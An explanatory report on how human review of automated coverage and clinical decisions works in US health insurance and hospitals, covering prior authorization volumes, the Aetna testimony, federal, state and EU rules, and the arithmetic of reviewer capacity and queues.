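# Human review of automated decisions in healthcare and insurance when decisions outpace the reviewers

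## What human review is and where it sits in medical and insurance decisions

Human review means that a person examines an automated recommendation or decision and has the power to change it. In American health care, it applies mainly to software that health insurers use to help decide which treatments they will pay for, and software that hospitals use to warn clinicians, read scans and draft text. Many laws and company policies require a person to check the output before it affects a patient. But the check may not be able to change the decision, because software can produce decisions much faster than people can read the files behind them. A nominal review is one that formally meets the requirement but could not have changed the decision.

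### The path of one request

Suppose a doctor wants a patient to have an MRI of the lower back, and the patient's insurer requires prior authorization. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a chapter by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, defines prior authorization as a process in which payers require providers to get approval before providing certain items, services or drugs.

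The doctor's office starts the process, typically by sending the insurer a request with medical records and a letter explaining why the patient needs the scan. The request often goes by fax, according to *Prior Authorization FAQs*, a guide from AHIP, the insurers' trade association. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) points out that insurers have no direct access to patients' records and rely on summaries that non-clinical staff often prepare. The reviewer therefore sees only what someone else chose to include.

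The insurer's software then processes the request, and nobody at the insurer has to act at this point. In a flow chart from Magellan Healthcare (2019), a company that handles authorizations for health plans, office staff submit the request by phone or through a web portal. The company checks that the patient is eligible, and the staff answer questions from an algorithm, which may approve the request immediately. In another version, the software is linked to the doctor's electronic records, and the approval can arrive before the patient has left the office.

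If the algorithm does not approve the scan, an initial reviewer, commonly a nurse, looks at the records and asks for more if they are incomplete. The reviewer may approve the scan or, if refusal seems likely, send the request to a medical director, a doctor whom the insurer employs or contracts to decide coverage and sign denials. In much of the market, a person must be involved at this step. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run plans that provide US Medicare benefits for a fixed payment per member, a physician or other suitably expert professional must review the request before the plan refuses it on medical grounds, according to a legal summary that Arushi Pandya co-wrote. The treating doctor may also step in. Under the written policy of MedStar Family Choice, a Maryland health plan, the doctor can give the medical director further clinical information about a pending or denied hospital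 case in a call.

A letter then goes out with the decision. A federal rule cut the time limit for standard requests in Medicaid managed care from 14 days to 7, according to MACPAC's *Prior Authorization in Medicaid* (2024). If the letter refuses the scan in whole or in part, it is called an adverse determination, or a denial. The patient or the doctor may appeal, though few do, and the first appeal goes back to the same insurer. *New OIG Report Examines Prior Authorization Denials in Medicaid MCOs*, from the health policy research organization KFF, explains that independent outside review is automatic when a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its denial, but not in Medicaid managed care.

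The nurse and the medical director assess medical necessity, which means whether the patient's condition justifies the care under the plan's coverage rules. For a back scan, the rule might depend on how long the pain has lasted and what the patient has already tried. Insurers also refuse requests for reasons that require no clinical judgment, such as when the contract excludes the service. State laws that require human review do not necessarily cover those refusals, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

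Claims review resembles prior authorization but happens after the care, when the insurer decides whether and how much to pay. Concurrent review happens during treatment, for example when a plan decides whether to keep paying for a stay in a rehabilitation hospital. When medical necessity is at issue, people in the industry often call all three utilization review, although KFF warns that state and federal definitions differ.

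### How many requests, and how much software

The best public count of prior authorization decisions is for Medicare Advantage. Its insurers made 52.8 million in 2024, up from 49.8 million in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). That is 1.7 per member, or about 144,000 a day. The insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. A partial refusal might allow 10 therapy sessions when the doctor asked for 14. Requests per member ranged from 0.6 at Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals, to 3.0 at Elevance and Centene. Traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly, requires prior authorization for only a few services and completed about 628,000 reviews in fiscal 2024. Since January 2026 it has also been testing AI-assisted prior authorization for selected services in six states.

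Plans report these decisions as totals for each contract, so the national figures don't distinguish approvals by software from approvals by nurses. The usual source on how widely insurers use software is a survey by insurance regulators in 16 states. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), covers 93 companies, which had until January 2025 to respond. Of these, 78 (84%) used AI or machine learning in their health insurance operations.

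The 84% is easy to overinterpret because it covers marketing and fraud detection as well as coverage decisions, and because the survey defined AI broadly. Humphreys (2025), writing for the regulators in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, explained that the definition included generalized linear models, a standard family of statistical regressions. The answers on prior authorization are more informative. Among the 76 companies that sell individual coverage, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for approval, and 29 of those had it in production. For denials, the numbers were nine and four. Even these counts are rough, because on a different question only 18 companies reported having a prior authorization tool in production.

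NAIC also asked companies how much of their AI runs without a person. Excluding linear models, 54 of 84 companies answered that none of their algorithms did. If that is right, a person is involved in some way with most of these systems, but the answers don't show what that person sees or how long they spend looking at it.

### The hospital counterpart

Clinicians check automated output too, usually while treating someone. Prescribing software warns that a new drug may interact with one the patient already takes, and the doctor cancels the order or dismisses the warning. A program marks a possible bleed on a head scan, and a radiologist agrees or disagrees before signing the report. A language model drafts a reply to a patient's question about a test result, and a nurse or doctor edits and sends it.

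These reviewers are generally better placed than an insurer's medical director because they can open the full record, and some can examine the patient. But haste affects the three tasks differently. It can lead a doctor to dismiss an alert unread or to send a draft unread. The first is an example of alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss warnings, including correct ones, because there are too many. The second is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

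Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that automation bias is most likely where the machine is usually right, because it is then rational for people to give their attention to other work. If nothing goes wrong for some time, the inattention can become what earlier psychologists called "learned carelessness". At least one insurer in the NAIC survey monitors the timing of reviewers' decisions for signs of automation bias. Sterz and colleagues also mention that critics see an irony in medical diagnosis and other fields, where developers build a system to outdo human experts and those same experts then have to catch its mistakes.

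### Before, during or after the decision

"A human in the loop" can describe very different arrangements. In the strictest, nothing takes effect until a person approves it, as when a medical director signs a denial or a clinician clicks to approve a drafted message. In principle, this limits the system to the reviewer's pace. When cases arrive faster than that, either a queue forms or reviewers spend less time on each one.

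A second arrangement lets the machine act while a person watches and can step in. In a hospital, an insulin pump may adjust its own dose while a nurse monitors it. An insurer might let software approve requests all day while a supervisor follows the approval rate and can switch the tool off. Speed is less of an obstacle here, but the arrangement works only if the person notices problems in time, and a supervisor who sees only totals will not notice one wrong decision.

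The last option is to review decisions afterwards, through appeals or audits. This suits reversible errors. If an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a completed scan, paying later repairs most of the damage. But if it wrongly refuses to approve a monthly infusion in advance, the patient may fall ill while the appeal is pending.

Sterz and colleagues count both intervening while a system is running and reversing its faulty decisions as human oversight. That is reasonable for their purposes, but the difference matters a great deal to patients. Laws about denials mostly aim to require human approval before a decision takes effect, which in principle protects patients best but takes the most reviewer time.

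### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who is going to matter needs information about the case, time to take it in, the competence to judge it and the authority to decide otherwise. The reviewer must also be able to disagree without paying for it. Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, psychology and philosophy, reach a similar list by asking when a person can actually reduce a risk. Their answer has four conditions, and they hold that oversight is effective if and only if the person meets all of them:

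- causal power, meaning the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the available interventions would do;
- self-control, meaning the person can choose any course of action open to them and follow it through;
- fitting intentions, meaning the person wants to do the job properly.

Authority is part of causal power, but it can be fake. According to the paper, a person may have only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or interventions that the workplace disregards by default. An override that the insurer's next system routinely reverses would also be a pseudo-option.

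Information belongs under epistemic access, where AI may do harm even when a person makes the final decision. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) write of a "toothless human-in-the-loop". One of their concerns is that a tool that gathers the evidence and writes the summary may also lead the reviewer to a particular answer. They present this as a concern, not a measured effect, and say there is little concrete evidence on how well these tools work in insurance.

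The four conditions do not include time or competence, though both affect whether the conditions are met. Someone with only seconds to react may not learn enough to act well, and if the chance to override lasts only an instant, they also lose the power to intervene. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of the definition because it overlaps with the other conditions, but they doubt that an incompetent overseer could be effective. For example, a physician who knows a disease well can better tell when a system has misdiagnosed it.

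Penalties for disagreeing with the machine affect a reviewer's intentions. Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions can make them more careful. But when only overrides require a written report, a reviewer who doubts the machine's output but cannot fully explain why may let it stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs, adds that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, though it cannot rule out bad ones.

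This definition is deliberately vague, since what counts as sufficient review depends on the setting. It does not specify, for example, how many minutes an insurer should spend on a spinal surgery file. The definition rests on an argument, but there is some experimental support for the link it draws between choice and responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link to a drone crash, than participants who had one. The experiment did not involve coverage decisions, and it measured what people felt, not how many errors they caught. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that signing a decision makes reviewers feel responsible for it when they had no real choice.

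### An older case: the Aetna testimony

Human review can be nominal even when no AI is involved. Jay Ken Iinuma was a medical director for the insurer Aetna in Southern California from 2012 to 2015. He testified in an October 2016 deposition that he had never looked at patients' records before approving or denying care, according to CNN's *Former Aetna medical director admits to not reviewing patient records; investigation launched*. Nurses reviewed the records and made recommendations to him, and he said Aetna had trained him to work this way. He did nearly all the work online and might phone a nurse for more details about once a month.

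The deposition came from a lawsuit by Gillen Washington, a young man with a rare immune disorder who had been receiving immunoglobulin infusions for years. In 2014 Aetna refused a monthly dose because his blood work was out of date. While he was appealing, he developed pneumonia and was hospitalized with a collapsed lung, according to KFF Health News' *California's Regulators To Investigate Aetna's Medical Coverage Decisions*. Iinuma had the authority to approve the dose but, by his own account, lacked the information and competence to know whether he should. He admitted that he did not know the condition, its proper treatment, or what would happen if the infusions stopped, as Bach (2018) reported in *Aetna Under Investigation After Former Exec Admits Denying Care*.

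Aetna disputed this account, saying the remarks were taken out of context. It released a new sworn statement in which Iinuma said that he had misunderstood the question and had looked at the relevant portions of records, though not at whole files. By then four states were investigating, according to AJMC's *Connecticut, Colorado, and Washington Join California in Aetna Probe* (2018). Aetna also had an argument on the merits, because its criteria called for current blood tests and Washington had put them off for months, although his own doctor had told him more than once to come in. A medical director who read every page might therefore have refused the dose as well. A specialist could have judged whether a late blood test justified stopping the treatment, which Iinuma said he was in no position to do.

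Even on the second account, he worked from nurses' summaries, much as a reviewer today may work from one written by a language model. According to Pearson's *Aetna settles with patient who sued for coverage denial*, Aetna settled the case in 2019 on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided which account was true.

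## What the rules require of the human reviewer

Iinuma first said that he decided cases without opening the patients' records. Whether an insurer may still decide cases that way depends mostly on who covers the patient. Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and employer plans each have their own federal rules, and since 2024 a growing number of states have passed laws on insurers' use of AI. Almost all of the AI provisions concern denials for lack of medical necessity. They generally let insurers use software to approve requests that nobody has read.

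### Medicare Advantage

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) published the most detailed federal rule in the Federal Register (2023), and it has applied since January 2024. A physician or other professional must review a full or partial medical denial before it goes out. That reviewer needs a current, unrestricted license and expertise in the relevant field, including knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria.

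Many people could meet that description. In its replies to public comments, CMS confirmed that a registered nurse might qualify. It also declined to require that the reviewer share the treating doctor's specialty, so a generalist with relevant training or experience can do the review. Plans had objected that matching specialties would cost too much. One commenter added that some areas have only one or two specialists of a given type, who might then have to review care in which they have a financial interest. The rules don't require a physician until the first appeal.

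The rule is stricter about what the decision must consider. The current text in eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, requires plans to consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes, along with Medicare's coverage criteria. CMS explained that plans must look at each patient's circumstances and may not use software that ignores them. Plans also may not apply InterQual or MCG, two widely used commercial sets of coverage criteria, in isolation.

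The CMS rule does not require the person who signs a denial to read all the patient's materials. Several commenters complained that medical directors often decide without up-to-date patient data. They asked CMS to give medical directors direct access to all the relevant information a plan holds and to make them responsible for reviewing it. CMS declined, answering that the plan and its reviewing staff must examine the patient's materials and that the medical director is already responsible for the clinical accuracy of every medical necessity decision. A plan could therefore probably still have a nurse read the file and a medical director sign the denial, as long as the nurse had enough expertise to count as the reviewer.

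McDermott Will & Schulte's *CMS Releases Guidance on Coverage Criteria, Utilization Management and Use of AI* (2024) summarizes CMS's February 2024 answers to Medicare Advantage plans' questions about software. Plans may use software to assist with a decision, but they cannot end a patient's care after a hospital stay solely because of a prediction of how long the patient will need it. Nor can they refuse a hospital admission or downgrade it to an observation stay based on an algorithm alone. According to AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use of AI by Medicare Advantage Plans*, the guidance prohibits plans from using algorithms that base decisions on a larger data set "instead of" the patient's own history, doctor's recommendations or notes.

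This test suited the software that worried people at the time, which compared a patient with thousands of similar ones and produced a number of days of care. It is a weaker safeguard against a language model that reads the whole chart, because such a model does consider individual circumstances, at least in form, and may consider more of them than a hurried nurse would. Most of the protection may therefore have to come from the separate requirement that a qualified person review the denial.

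To check compliance, CMS planned audits in 2024 of plans that serve nearly 90% of Medicare Advantage members, with penalties that could include fines and limits on enrollment. It has been less willing to demand evidence about the quality of review. The 2023 rule requires each plan to have a committee, made up mostly of practicing physicians, that approves its authorization policies every year. CMS rejected a commenter's suggestion that the committee also study data on reviewers' errors, system errors and excessive denials. In November 2024 the agency proposed that plans ensure equitable service whether decisions come from "humans or automated systems". The final rule of April 2025 left this out, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

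### Medicaid and employer plans

Medicaid managed care has a simpler rule. According to KFF, "an individual" with appropriate expertise must make any decision to deny services. That seems to exclude a denial by software alone, although the regulations do not explicitly address AI. States can add requirements through their contracts with plans, such as disclosure of where the plans use AI.

The main law for private employers' plans is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which the Department of Labor enforces. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of health claims. The department has not yet explained what "full and fair" means when an AI tool is involved, so employers' plans have much less guidance than Medicare Advantage plans. ERISA also requires those who run a plan to act in members' interests and monitor their vendors. KFF notes that courts and regulators have rarely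 applied these duties to health plans, and that members who sued their employers over them have not succeeded so far.

ERISA also limits what states can do. It overrides many state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans, but it lets states regulate insurance, including the policies that some employers buy from insurers. Other employers self-insure, which means that they pay their workers' medical bills themselves and typically hire an insurer or another company to process the claims. ERISA does not let states treat a self-insured private employer's plan as insurance, and most workers with employer coverage are in such plans. Two patients in Phoenix might have the same insurer's logo on their cards and the same medical director deciding their cases, yet Arizona's law would probably protect only the one whose employer bought a policy.

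*An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) describes a way around this proposed by the law professor Jennifer Oliva. States would regulate coverage software as a product, much as the federal government regulates risky medical devices. The vendor would have to validate the software before selling it, whichever kind of plan used it. ERISA has not traditionally overridden product safety laws, which apply to everyone. Oliva accepts that courts might rule differently. If they did, the law would still reach insured employer plans and Medicaid plans, but not self-insured plans.

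### How the state laws differ

California's law has applied since January 1, 2025, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*. Under AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI tool, algorithm or other software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that. The clinician must review and consider the requesting doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. The law covers requests made before and during treatment, and reviews afterwards.

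Arizona State Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial of a prior authorization or claim that involves medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The law took effect after June 30, 2026. The Arizona Medical Association welcomed it as a safeguard against AI in *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* (2025). The enacted text does not mention AI, although an earlier House version would have banned AI denials outright.

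The table lists these alongside the federal rules and the other main state laws. Its entries for the 2026 laws draw on *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026), and those for several earlier laws draw on KFF and the Kansas Legislative Research Department.

| Rule | In force | Decisions covered | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | January 1, 2024 | Medical necessity denials | Qualified professional reviews; plan considers the patient's history and notes |
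| Medicaid managed care | Existing rule | Denials of service | An individual with suitable expertise decides |
| Employer plans (ERISA) | Existing rule | Health claims | "Full and fair" review |
| California SB 1120 | January 1, 2025 | Medical necessity, before, during or after care | Competent clinician decides after considering history and circumstances |
| Illinois | Enacted 2024 | Medical necessity denials | "Clinical peer" decides; no sole use of an automated process |
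| Texas SB 815 | Enacted 2025 | Medical necessity denials | AI may not make the denial |
| Nebraska LB 77 | Enacted 2025 | Medical necessity denials, delays and changes | AI output may not be the sole basis |
| Maryland HB 820 | Enacted 2025 | Utilization review | AI tool must use the patient's history and circumstances |
| Arizona HB 2175 | After June 30, 2026 | Medical necessity denials, before or after care | Medical director reviews each one, using independent judgment |
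| Indiana HB 1271 | July 1, 2026 | Cuts to the billing code on a claim | Health professional reviews the medical record; AI may not be the sole basis |
| Alabama SB 63 | October 1, 2026 | Prior authorization | AI tool must use the patient's history and circumstances |
| Washington SB 5395 | Enacted March 2026 | Prior authorization | Qualified professional decides; no sole reliance on AI |
| Utah SB 319 | January 1, 2027 | Prior authorization | Professional's judgment must be independent of the AI's recommendation |
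| Georgia SB 544 | January 1, 2027 | Prior authorization | Licensed provider reviews and approves each denial |

Indiana's law is unusual because it concerns payment. Insurers sometimes "downcode" a claim, paying for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. From July 2026, insurers in Indiana may not do this based on AI alone, without a health professional's review of the patient's record. The law also bars doctors and hospitals from using AI to submit claims that no provider or billing professional has reviewed. Georgia's law, by contrast, expressly permits the use of AI in the decision, as long as a licensed provider reviews and approves any denial.

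The Maryland and Alabama rules apply mainly to the software. Alabama insurers must certify each year that their AI does not rely on group data sets and that they monitor its accuracy. A second Maryland law, in force since June 2026, also requires reports on denials and lets the insurance commissioner investigate a sharp rise in them. These provisions may improve the recommendations reviewers see, but they don't give reviewers more time or freedom to reject them.

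Some states also address this through general insurance supervision. In 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin that covers every kind of state-regulated insurance, including claims handling. By April 2026 at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it, according to KFF. The bulletin tells insurers to keep written controls on their AI and says that existing law applies to decisions that AI supports. Colorado requires life insurers to set up a governance framework and report how they review their models, and it scheduled similar rules for health and auto insurers for October 2025. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis has proposed restricting the use of AI to process insurance claims. These measures focus more on the insurer's system as a whole than on how a person reviews an individual case.

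### "Sole basis" and independent judgment

An example shows how Nebraska's wording differs from Arizona's. Suppose software recommends refusing a spinal operation and supplies a one-page summary. A medical director reads the summary for twenty seconds, agrees and signs.

A state rule that AI may not be the "sole basis" of a denial clearly forbids only denials in which no person took part. If a doctor considered the software's recommendation, the insurer can argue that the decision had two bases. A regulator could answer that the doctor added nothing, but would have to prove it.

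California's wording is harder to satisfy because it lists what the clinician must consider. An insurer whose reviewers saw only a diagnosis code and a recommendation would have trouble showing that it complied. But the law does not specify whether the clinician must open the record, and the summary in the example might mention all the listed items. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether reading that summary counts as "reviewing and considering" them.

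Arizona's law comes closest to prohibiting what the medical director did. A doctor may agree with the software but must reach that view independently and can't rely only on its recommendation. The same rule applies to recommendations from "any other source," which includes people. A medical director who simply adopted a nurse's recommendation, the practice Iinuma first described, would therefore break the rule even with no AI involved. Utah's law will require similar independence, but only from AI.

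Arizona's version also has the advantage that an insurer can't escape it by disputing what counts as AI. David Cordani, chief executive of the insurer Cigna, told a congressional committee that AI is "never used for a denial", according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. A spokesperson said the company's process for denying claims, now the subject of lawsuits, "is not powered by AI". A simple matching program may not be AI in the ordinary sense, but it can still produce denials faster than doctors can read them. California avoids part of this problem by also covering algorithms and "other software".

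### What a required signature is worth

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the state laws have a more serious weakness than their limited reach. He told KFF Health News that most of the legislation he has seen would require a person to sign off on a decision that AI proposes, but does not specify what that means or provide a clear way to tell how much review is enough. He also expects reviewers to develop automation bias over time.

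The texts largely support him. The Medicare Advantage rule and the California and Arizona laws set no minimum time per case, no maximum number of cases per reviewer and no test of whether reviewers catch errors. California does set deadlines, but these only limit how long an insurer may take, so a reviewer can meet them by finishing in a few seconds. Once the insurer has the information it needs, it must decide an ordinary request within five business days and an urgent one within 72 hours. It may take longer if it needs an expert's opinion or another test, so a difficult case need not be rushed.

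The criticism is less fair to the better-drafted laws on two other points. California and Medicare Advantage specify what information the decision must reflect, and Arizona and Utah require independence. These provisions address two of the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues, knowledge of the case and the power to decide otherwise, but they do little to ensure that a reviewer with a long queue can use either.

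One reply to Schwarcz is that a signature makes somebody accountable. In California, a written denial to a doctor must include the responsible professional's name and a direct telephone number or extension, so the doctor can call and ask why. A reviewer who expects such calls has a reason to know the file, and an insurer that lists one name on thousands of denials creates evidence against itself. The state can also fine an insurer for each breach of the review requirements. This accountability seems a real benefit, and it adds little expense.

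Accountability is weaker without personal consequences. Under the House version of Arizona's bill, a provider who denied a claim without individual review would have committed "unprofessional conduct", which normally means grounds for discipline by a licensing board. The enacted law omits this provision and specifies no penalty. In Medicare Advantage, a plan's medical director is responsible for the accuracy of every medical necessity decision the plan makes. No single doctor could check every decision at a large plan, so the director's responsibility there is managerial.

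Arguably, insurers already had to investigate claims properly, whatever tools they used. In the case that best supports this, described by KFF, the Department of Labor alleged that a large claims administrator had denied claims automatically and in bulk, without assessing whether each was medically necessary under the plan's terms. The department relied on ERISA's ordinary claims rules and duties to members, and needed no law about AI. The administrator settled, and a fund now compensates members for improper denials.

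That case shows that general law can apply to an automated process, including in the employer plans that state laws don't cover. But the allegation was that nobody had reviewed the denials. A similar case would be harder to win against an insurer that could produce a doctor's signature on each denial, and a settlement doesn't establish for other insurers how much review is enough. Private lawsuits over UnitedHealth's algorithm and others may eventually clarify this.

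The insurance contract itself can also constrain the reviewer, which neither reply addresses. Medical necessity used to be a broad standard that a doctor applied to the patient. *Rules of Medical Necessity* (Schwarcz and Monahan, 2021) documents a shift toward very detailed rules, which insurers increasingly write into their policies. If a contract covers an operation only after six months of a particular therapy, a reviewer can check whether the patient met that condition. This leaves less room for independent medical judgment, and a careful doctor may reach the same refusal as the software. Medicare Advantage limits this practice by forbidding plans to deny basic benefits under criteria that Medicare's rules don't allow, and by requiring them to publish their own criteria.

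### The European rules

European law describes the overseer's role more fully. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. The regulation applies to health and life insurers, and the word "solely" creates the same difficulty as in Nebraska. The EU's Court of Justice reduced that difficulty in 2023, when it held in a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

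Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. This is closer to what Schwarcz finds missing, although it also sets no amount of time for review. For life and health insurance, the Act's high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing but does not mention claims decisions. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

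### The insurers' pledge and the fight over state laws

Many American insurers promised in 2025 that medical professionals would review prior authorization denials that involve clinical issues, according to KFF. In principle, the promise can help patients whom state law cannot, because an insurer could also apply it to the self-insured plans it administers. But the pledge is voluntary and, like a law that requires a signature, it doesn't guarantee that the reviewer examines the case closely. AHIP says that companies need a consistent national approach.

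The Trump administration also wants national rules, with fewer restrictions. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried and failed to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the federal budget law. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended withholding AI-related federal funds from states with "burdensome" AI rules. In December, an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In a 2026 framework, the administration asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws but preserve states' general powers to prevent fraud and protect consumers.

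An executive order does not repeal a state law. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, told KFF Health News that the December order might be unconstitutional because the power to override state law generally comes from Congress. She thought a legal challenge would very likely succeed. All the 2026 laws in the table passed between March and May, after the order.

An act of Congress would be a more serious threat. It could void the California and Nebraska provisions on AI, depending on how Congress defined the state laws it meant to displace. That definition would not affect the federal rules for Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and employer plans. Arizona's law might also be hard to displace, since it regulates what medical directors do and does not mention AI.

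## How volume, time per case and staffing limit review

The main American rules leave the time per case to the insurer. How closely anyone can look at a denial therefore depends largely on how many denials there are and how many reviewers the insurer pays. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of cases that need review in a given period. L is the reviewer time each case needs for a review as thorough as the institution requires. C is review capacity, the reviewer time available for these reviews in the same period. If a plan has 1,000 cases a week that need 15 minutes each, reviewing them all takes 250 hours. Six reviewers working 40-hour weeks have only 240 hours, so they can't review every case as thoroughly as required.

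Naito also gives a formula for the number of errors that reviewers miss. Let p be the probability that the software is wrong about a case, and d the catch rate, the share of its errors that reviewers find and correct. The software makes Vp errors, reviewers catch Vpd of them, and Vp(1−d) remain. Institutions generally see only the errors that their reviewers catch. If reviewers hurry and catch fewer, the insurer's records will show fewer errors, and the software may seem to have improved.

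More accurate software lowers p, but the total can still rise if volume grows faster than p falls. In one of Naito's examples, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

### Two ways to review 300,000 cases

Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing 300,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds per claim, one doctor could review them all in 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work. At four minutes per claim, the review would take 20,000 hours. (Both times come from accounts of insurers' practice, covered under bulk sign-off.) A full-time reviewer works about 320 hours in two months, so the insurer would need about 63 reviewers if they spent every paid hour on cases, or 84 if they spent a quarter of their time in meetings and on calls with doctors.

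Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases, or 15,000 in total, and reviewers catch 80% of these errors when they spend four minutes on each case and 5% when they spend 1.2 seconds.

| | 1.2 seconds per case | Four minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer hours | 100 | 20,000 |
| Full-time reviewers | Less than one | About 63 |
| Errors caught | 750 | 12,000 |
| Errors remaining | 14,250 | 3,000 |

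The hours are calculated from the review times, but the error rate and both catch rates are invented for illustration. The example also assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct recommendation. On these figures, the slower review prevents 11,250 wrong refusals for 19,900 extra hours, or one for every 1.8 hours. Most patients would consider that worthwhile, but the insurer may not, because it pays for both the extra reviewing and the care it would otherwise have refused.

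By the same arithmetic, the country appears to have enough doctors to review denials. Medicare Advantage insurers, whose plans have roughly 31 million members, refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Reviewing those refusals would occupy about 140 people full-time at four minutes per request, or about 1,070 at half an hour. The true number would be higher, since doctors also review requests that they end up approving, but the obstacle to reviewing denials seems to be mainly cost. Reviewing all 52.8 million decisions for half an hour each would take nearly 14,000 people, which helps explain why the laws concentrate on denials.

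### What gives when the work exceeds the time

Suppose the insurer in the example has ten reviewers instead of 63. They have 3,200 hours for 20,000 hours of work. Naito calls available hours divided by required hours the coverage ratio, which here is 0.16. The reviewers could give 48,000 cases the full four minutes and leave 252,000 unread, or they could spend about 38 seconds on every case. They could also give every case four minutes, but this would take more than a year, and new cases would keep arriving.

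The law rules out some of these choices. Deadlines limit how long cases can wait. Where a clinician must decide every medical denial, the insurer can't leave denials unread. It could approve the requests it has no time to review, since the rules generally let software approve, but it would then have to pay for the care. If it won't do that or hire more people, reviewers have to spend less time on each case. Regulators would find this hard to notice, because denial letters still go out on time with a doctor's name on them. Naito describes the same pattern in overloaded institutions generally, where reviewers keep approving and reporting throughput as before.

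### Why queues form before the limit

A team can fall behind even when it has enough hours on average. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) applies standard queueing theory to people who review the cases an AI system is unsure about. The team's utilization is the number of cases that arrive for review each hour divided by the number the whole team can finish in an hour. It must stay below one, or the queue grows without limit.

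Waits lengthen well before reviewers reach full capacity because cases arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. Reviewers can't use idle time from a quiet hour in a busy one. As their utilization rises, they have less spare time to clear the backlog from one busy spell before the next begins.

The simplest model has one reviewer with utilization ρ, random arrivals, and handle times that vary randomly around an average. Over a long period, the number of cases present rises from any level to the next as often as it falls back, so n + 1 cases are ρ times as likely to be present as n, and the average number present is ρ/(1−ρ). A new case has to wait for all of them, so its average wait is ρ/(1−ρ) times the average handle time. That is 4 handle times at 80% utilization, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

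These waits would not matter much for many insurers. If each case takes four minutes, 19 handle times is 76 minutes, which is trivial against a deadline of several days. Waits are even shorter in large teams, because a new case can go to whoever is free first. By the standard formula for several reviewers, a four-minute case would wait less than a minute on average if 63 people shared one queue at 95% utilization. But for a lone specialist whose cases take an hour each, the average wait at 95% utilization would be 19 working hours, or more than two working days. Requiring reviewers to share the treating doctor's specialty, as some commenters wanted CMS to do, would split large teams into small ones and make such long waits more common.

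### Staff change speed under load

Queueing formulas usually assume that people work at a constant speed. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, tested this at a large US teaching hospital, using records of about 3,000 heart and chest surgery patients and more than 17,000 trips by patient transport staff. Both services sped up when they were busy. A 10% increase in load shortened surgical patients' stays by about two days, or 20%, and a 20% increase shortened the average trip by half a minute.

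The surgical unit could not keep this up. When load remained 1% above average for a week, patients stayed about six hours longer. The researchers also linked a 10% increase in sustained overwork to a 2% higher risk of death, and the early discharges to a small increase in mortality. They included the transport staff partly because a surgical unit can speed up by sending patients home too soon, whereas a porter still has to complete the trip.

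*Past the Point of Speeding Up* found a different pattern in two years of inpatient data from 203 California hospitals. Stays first grew longer as hospitals filled up, and hospitals discharged patients early to relieve the congestion only past a tipping point. In both studies, though, patients sometimes received less time when load was heavy.

*Queue & AI* (2026) offers a theory of how congestion might limit people's checking of AI drafts. After a quick look, an experienced reviewer roughly estimates how likely a draft is to contain an error, and checks it properly only if that likelihood exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises with congestion, because time spent on one draft delays everything behind it. It falls if a missed error would do more harm or if checking is more effective. Checking also adds to the congestion, so further checks cause more delay.

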